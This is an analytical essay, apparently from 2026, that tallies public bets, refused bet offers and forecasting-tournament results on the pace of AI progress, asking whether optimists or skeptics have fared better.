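He might have won. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed goals before 2030. Marcus judges such tests much more strictly. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

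In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus had offered $1 million, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus writes in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer.

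Marcus added that he wouldn't have taken Musk's side either. He understood the claim to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any person could do, so a single counterexample would defeat it. Sweeping claims attract attention, but this weakness generally makes them bad bets for the people backing them.

On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he once more offered to bet Musk $1 million and again got no reply.

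Musk's failure to accept these offers is weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own predictions. Wadhwa and Marcus argued that he should either take the bet or admit that his statements were little more than hunches. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so he had little to gain by accepting even if he was sincere. The offers are also weak evidence of Marcus's confidence. In a prediction market on the 2024 offer, 93% of participants, including Marcus himself, thought Musk wouldn't accept, and offering a large bet carries little risk when the other person will probably ignore it.

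People with less money than Musk have also turned down bets. In early 2025 Vasco Grilo offered a $10,000 bet in *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. He would pay if a Metaculus question showed that superintelligent AI had arrived by the end of 2028, and collect if it hadn't. He wrote to several prominent people worried about AI and reported "no success so far". He thought the most likely reason was that they didn't really believe superintelligent AI would come so soon.

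His readers suggested another explanation, that many such people expect superintelligence to be a disaster, after which a winner might never be paid or might have no use for the money. If *q* is the chance of being paid after a win, the break-even probability of this even-odds bet rises from 50% to 1/(1 + *q*), which is 56% when *q* is 80%, 67% when *q* is 50%, and 91% when *q* is 10%. Grilo offered to move the deadline to make up for this. For example, a bettor with a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of being paid would gain $800 on average (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, times $10,000).

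Paying the pessimist in advance, as Caplan did with Yudkowsky, solves this problem more directly. But Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that none of Yudkowsky's many followers tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn did. This supports Grilo's explanation somewhat but not decisively, because a prepaid bet is a small loan, and people who want to spend money before the end of the world can borrow more elsewhere.

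Someone with a large sum to risk may also prefer financial markets. In the discussion of *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, a reader thought they would have the better side of another bet Grilo had suggested, but didn't want to stake much on it because options would probably pay better.

| Offer | Largest sum offered | Made | Deadline | Who would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and others to Musk | $500,000 | 2022 | 2029 | Still open |
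| Marcus and Hankejh to Musk | $10 million | 2024 | End of 2025 | Skeptic |
| Grilo to people who expect AI soon | $10,000 | 2025 | End of 2028 | Still open |
| deBoer to Alexander | $5,000 | 2026 | February 2029 | Still open |
| Marcus to Musk | $1 million | 2026 | End of 2027 | Still open |

Skeptics made all five refused offers, so the score may well leave out more wins for skeptics than for optimists. But only one of the deadlines has passed, and adding that result would change the score from 7–5 to 7–6.

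### Predictions without a stake

Optimists' mistakes are much easier to find among predictions that nobody bet on. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about that year. Nine, including Musk's, were too optimistic about AI, although the review calls some of these only "mostly" or "likely" false. In another of the nine, an X user predicted a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The best score was about 37%, according to the review.

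The list also includes Taelin, who said in 2024 that he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The review marks this prediction false. Nobody seems to have accepted the bet, so his optimism about AGI cost him nothing, whereas he paid out a $10,000 prize after being wrong as a skeptic of GPTs.

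Some of the misses were narrow. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that, in 2025, one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about nine months after his deadline, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In a tally of hits and misses, his forecast would count the same as the prediction that an AI agent called Manus, once it improved, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

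Skeptics also make mistakes without staking money on them. Aaronson recalls that on the evening before he learned of the Riemann proof, someone at dinner asked him whether AI would need "several more years" to find one. No tally will include that guess. But the review includes one skeptic's mistake, Jessica Taylor's 2023 prediction that some word puzzles would remain easy for people but too hard for AI. She judged that she had underestimated the models. The twelfth prediction, about training methods, was partly right and doesn't clearly belong to either side.

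### Victory posts, concessions and silence

The recent skeptics have been unusually open about losing. Barnett wrote a whole post to concede the 2022 bet, and it earned 132 points from readers, compared with 199 for the offer. Besiroglu conceded in a one-line note at the top of the offer. Litt's concession got him a profile in Be Giant. This openness may draw extra attention to skeptics' losses. If winners boasted and losers kept quiet, publicity would favor neither side, because every bet has one winner.

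Alexander announced in the headlines of two posts that he had won, but he apologized to Vitor in an open thread, a regular post for miscellaneous discussion. A reader who saw only the headlines would think he had won in 2022.

An optimist's win also tends to be more newsworthy, because it usually comes with a new model or a solved problem, and reporters who cover that have a reason to mention the bet. A skeptic wins when the deadline passes without the predicted event. Tim Lee won his driverless-car bet with Ryan Avent when the deadline, a girl's 16th birthday, passed, and neither man seems to have announced it. This bias in publicity remains after the deadlines pass, unlike the optimists' head start.

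Optimists' wins can also go unnoticed when the losers stay silent. Neither Vassar nor Caplan seems to have conceded in public. The review of 2025 predictions also mentions a bet that is missing from the table of twelve. Michael Druggan bet an X user called ludwigABAP $1,000 at even odds that Litt will say on December 31, 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research. Since Litt has already called OpenAI's ten results "a big deal", Druggan has almost certainly won. Counting his bet as near-settled would make the score 8–5.

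Nobody knows how many bets have lapsed without being reported. If the table includes every optimist win but only five of eight skeptic wins, skeptics actually lead 8–7. Unreported bets are a much less plausible explanation for the optimists' 6–1 lead since 2023, because the table would have to be missing at least six skeptic wins to reverse it.

### How many additions would reverse the count

Someone compiling a tally of settled bets can test it by listing refused offers and dated predictions next to the bets, then working out how many of those offers and predictions it would take to change which side is ahead.

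| Count | Optimists–skeptics | Skeptic wins needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve counted bets | 7–5 | 3 |
| Best-known eight | 6–2 | 5 |
| Ended or became clear from 2023 on | 6–1 | 6 |

If each person in the 2025 review had bet at even odds against someone who took the other side, skeptics would have won ten bets and optimists one. Nine of the skeptics' wins would have been against optimists, and the tenth would have come from Marcus's correct prediction that no AI would solve more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025. The optimists' win would have been against Taylor. These results alone would turn the optimists' 7–5 lead into an 8–15 deficit, and their 6–1 lead into a 7–11 deficit. The refused $10 million offer is not counted separately because it concerned Musk's prediction, which is already included.

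The reversal in the recent count is fragile, partly because three of the grades are open to dispute. The review calls Musk's prediction "mostly false" and one by Brundage "likely false", and it rejects Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code only "in the relevant sense". Without those three, skeptics lead by only 8–7, and also removing a prediction graded "false, but close" makes it a tie. The predictions also all concern 2025, so slow progress that year could have made many of them fail together.

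A fairer list would start with a fixed group of people and include everything they predicted. One reader of the review suggested collecting every testable prediction by about 100 prominent commentators on AI and having a program grade them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) does part of this by linking news reports to a numbered list of public forecasts, but someone still has to choose which forecasts go on the list.

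Even a complete list of dated predictions would be biased against optimists, because skeptics often say "never" instead of naming a year. When Taelin set his puzzle in 2024, he also wrote that no GPT would ever solve 20-symbol versions without running code. Such a list would omit that prediction because it has no deadline, even if a GPT has since proved him wrong.

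## How the bets compare with forecasting tournaments and surveys

The organizers of a forecasting tournament write the questions in advance and score everyone who answers them. A forecast therefore counts even if nobody would have bet against it, and optimists' failures count as much as their successes. Forecasters also have to state probabilities, which few bettors publish.

### The 2022 tournament

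The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the one that overlaps most with the bets, took place in 2022, the year of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

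Three of the AI results concern MATH, MMLU and an olympiad gold medal, which were also on Barnett and Besiroglu's list. The fourth concerns QuALITY, a test of how well a model understands long texts. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
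| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, as the skeptics who lost their bets had, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to one. But the same improvement in language models probably produced all four. If they count as a single result, the experts are favored by only about three to one.

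Paul Christiano's well-known loss to Eliezer Yudkowsky also looks less foolish beside these figures. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal, which was about the same as the experts' figure and more than three times the superforecasters'.

Experts had an advantage on AI, but across all the resolved questions, they and the superforecasters had nearly identical scores, and the small differences between groups were not statistically significant.

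The climate questions help explain why. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about them, but this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with the 0.32 million superforecasters had expected and the 0.60 million experts had expected.

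So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. AI may have been unusual, or the difference may be that hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, like driverless taxis, need someone to pay for, build and maintain them. The four AI outcomes in the table involved no such obstacles, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

Most individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. This supports what Barnett wrote about his own mistake in 2022, that he should have extended existing trends.

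### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly did much better on test scores. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI's progress through 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers of the 421 people who took part:

| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
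| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

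The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Its largest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the trend and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

All the questions had the same end date, so the timing gave optimists no advantage. But the forecasters were far from typical. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, after seeing three years of rapid progress. The survey shows that people could avoid underestimating test scores, but not that people in general had stopped doing so.

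The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters were about right on test scores and expected human-level AI by 2030, which would "naively" put the world on track for that date. But forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 were as accurate on the survey, so accuracy doesn't favor either group's date. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect test scores to rise fast and still expect general intelligence to take decades if they think tests are a poor guide to it.

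A more ambitious set of forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, it had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%.

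The 65% figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. A mistake in a published graph also makes one result ambiguous. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace that the graph showed, but at 104% of the pace that the authors' model implied once they had corrected the error.

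*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the same authors' overall estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the test-score predictions for mid-2025. Under either estimate, someone would have won by betting that AI would fall behind the scenario, but lost by betting that progress would stall.

### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey even though she had overestimated nearly every test score. In January 2026, she chose five fields and made two predictions in each. One was about a task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and the other was about a harder task that she gave 20%. She scored all ten in August, in a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026):

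| Field | 80% task | Result by August | 20% task | Result by August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | On track | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
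| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities were right, AI would do an average of five of the ten by the end of December. She judged that it had done about four by mid-August. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

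The pattern across fields resembles that of the bets. AI progressed much faster than she expected in mathematics and roughly as fast as she expected on practical tasks. She wrote that nobody could have missed the first wedding planned entirely by AI, since there is an obvious market for one. The birthday party puzzled her more, because AI seemed to have every skill needed to organize one, but she could find no example of it doing so.

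Even her mathematics result is open to argument. Several people told her that AI still couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. OpenAI's ten results from that month don't settle whether it could, because people helped turn them into manuscripts.

Cotra left much of the scoring to two AI models, which sometimes disagreed. One first counted the four-minute video as done, but when she asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She also acknowledged picking tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

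Her test-score forecasts were too optimistic for 2025 and too pessimistic for 2026, at least in mathematics. Christiano's record was similarly mixed.

### The expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the panel's questions are about later years, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

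*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance was the same every year. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem roughly one year after the experts answered.

Another question was about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The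 forecast was still far too low, but the jump in ability was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The research organization METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that most of the expected rise had happened in three weeks.

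The superforecasters on this panel were no longer more skeptical than the experts on such questions. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks with the same reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

A simple trend may also have been more accurate than the panel about when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. ForecastBench compares the predictions of the two groups. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to win in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the existing trend in October 2025 and got a date about a year away. In 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were likely about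 level. The panel's forecasts have not quite failed, because they were about when AI would win, and the finding of parity rests on a statistical extrapolation.

The bias Lehmann describes exaggerates how badly the panel has done in these early results, since only forecasts that were too cautious can fail before their deadlines. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament had the same flaw. It asked when AI would win gold, and it could be scored by 2025 only because AI had won. The 2022 questions about test scores are better evidence because they had fixed dates.

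### Revenue, public opinion and jobs

Forecasts of real-world use were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Forecasters' largest error in the 2025 survey was underestimating revenue by almost half. This was partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the three companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But forecasters also underestimated growth. They typically expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

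The people in the survey expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet their sales forecasts were far too low, which counts against the view that AI enthusiasts exaggerate its commercial value. Cotra's forecast of $17 billion was also too low. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI alone against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

Cotra's revenue forecast for 2026 may also prove too low. In her January predictions on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median of $110 billion for the three companies' revenue rate in December 2026. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. That would be well above her median, although she had given a 20% chance of at least $300 billion.

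Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not how much of their work it does. Direct measures of that have been less favorable to the optimists. AI sped up programming at AI companies less than *AI 2027* had forecast. The forecast started from too high an estimate of the speedup in early 2025, made before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to readers of the grading post, one of its authors said that AI had become more useful over the year and that their grade was arguably too harsh, because it also counted the wrong starting point against them.

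Forecasters overestimated public concern as well. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* called public attention its biggest error when it graded itself again in August 2026, though it said it might have chosen a bad measure. A person can think about AI every day and still consider the cost of living a bigger problem.

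Few forecasts of adoption have been scored. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One miss, listed on the report's page *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), was the prediction that a major retailer would make 5% of its online sales through AI agents. The predictions have no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate can't show whether the report was too optimistic. Forecasters who gave each prediction an even chance would have expected about that rate.

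Forecasts about jobs are even harder to use. LEAP asked what share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies would have a year of experience or less. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040, less than half its 2023 level. The first forecast date is the end of 2026, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. Even then, the result may reveal little about AI, because some panelists who expected weak hiring blamed the wider economy.

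An older tournament showed a similar difference between test scores and other measures. In 2019 the charity Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run 111 questions on AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 questions with clear answers and found no overall bias. But forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, though that could have been chance. Prieto warned that some questions had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

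Most of those questions closed before ChatGPT had much commercial effect, and the revenue trend has since reversed, so it is no longer safe to assume that AI generally does better on tests than in business.

It still holds for some kinds of work. Wiblin describes METR's rule of thumb for a set of tasks that AI completes half the time overall. AI always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Programmers find such a tool useful enough to pay for, but a company that wants to replace them needs AI that can do the last third too. This may be why sales can grow so fast even though AI still can't organize a wedding on its own.

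### What tournaments can't correct

Forecasters in a tournament do not need to find someone willing to bet against them, but somebody still chooses the questions. People interested in AI tend to ask about the tests that companies are trying hardest to pass, and scores on those tests rise quickly. Optimists would probably do worse in a tournament about everyday tasks, such as planning a wedding or loading a dishwasher. The outcomes of tournament questions also tend to be correlated, as the outcomes of the bets are.

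EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. On average, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University Study*, reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of technological events. That category covers much more than AI, so the finding doesn't contradict the results on AI tests, but it is evidence against any general rule that forecasters underrate technology.

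Companies can also make a question impossible to resolve after people have answered it. One question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of its models manipulating people. The company dropped that category in April 2025, so the question was left unresolved.

The wording of a question can also make survey results misleading. LEAP's organizers published a figure that looked like the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that they had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might answer that almost nobody will choose it, because it probably won't have happened. The organizers corrected their report after readers raised the problem.

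The most serious doubt is whether success on short, clear questions carries over to large, vague ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody knows whether it does for AGI. The 2022 tournament offers some related evidence. Participants who forecast the near future well did not differ noticeably from the others in their views on the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

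The tournament's next group of questions ends in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
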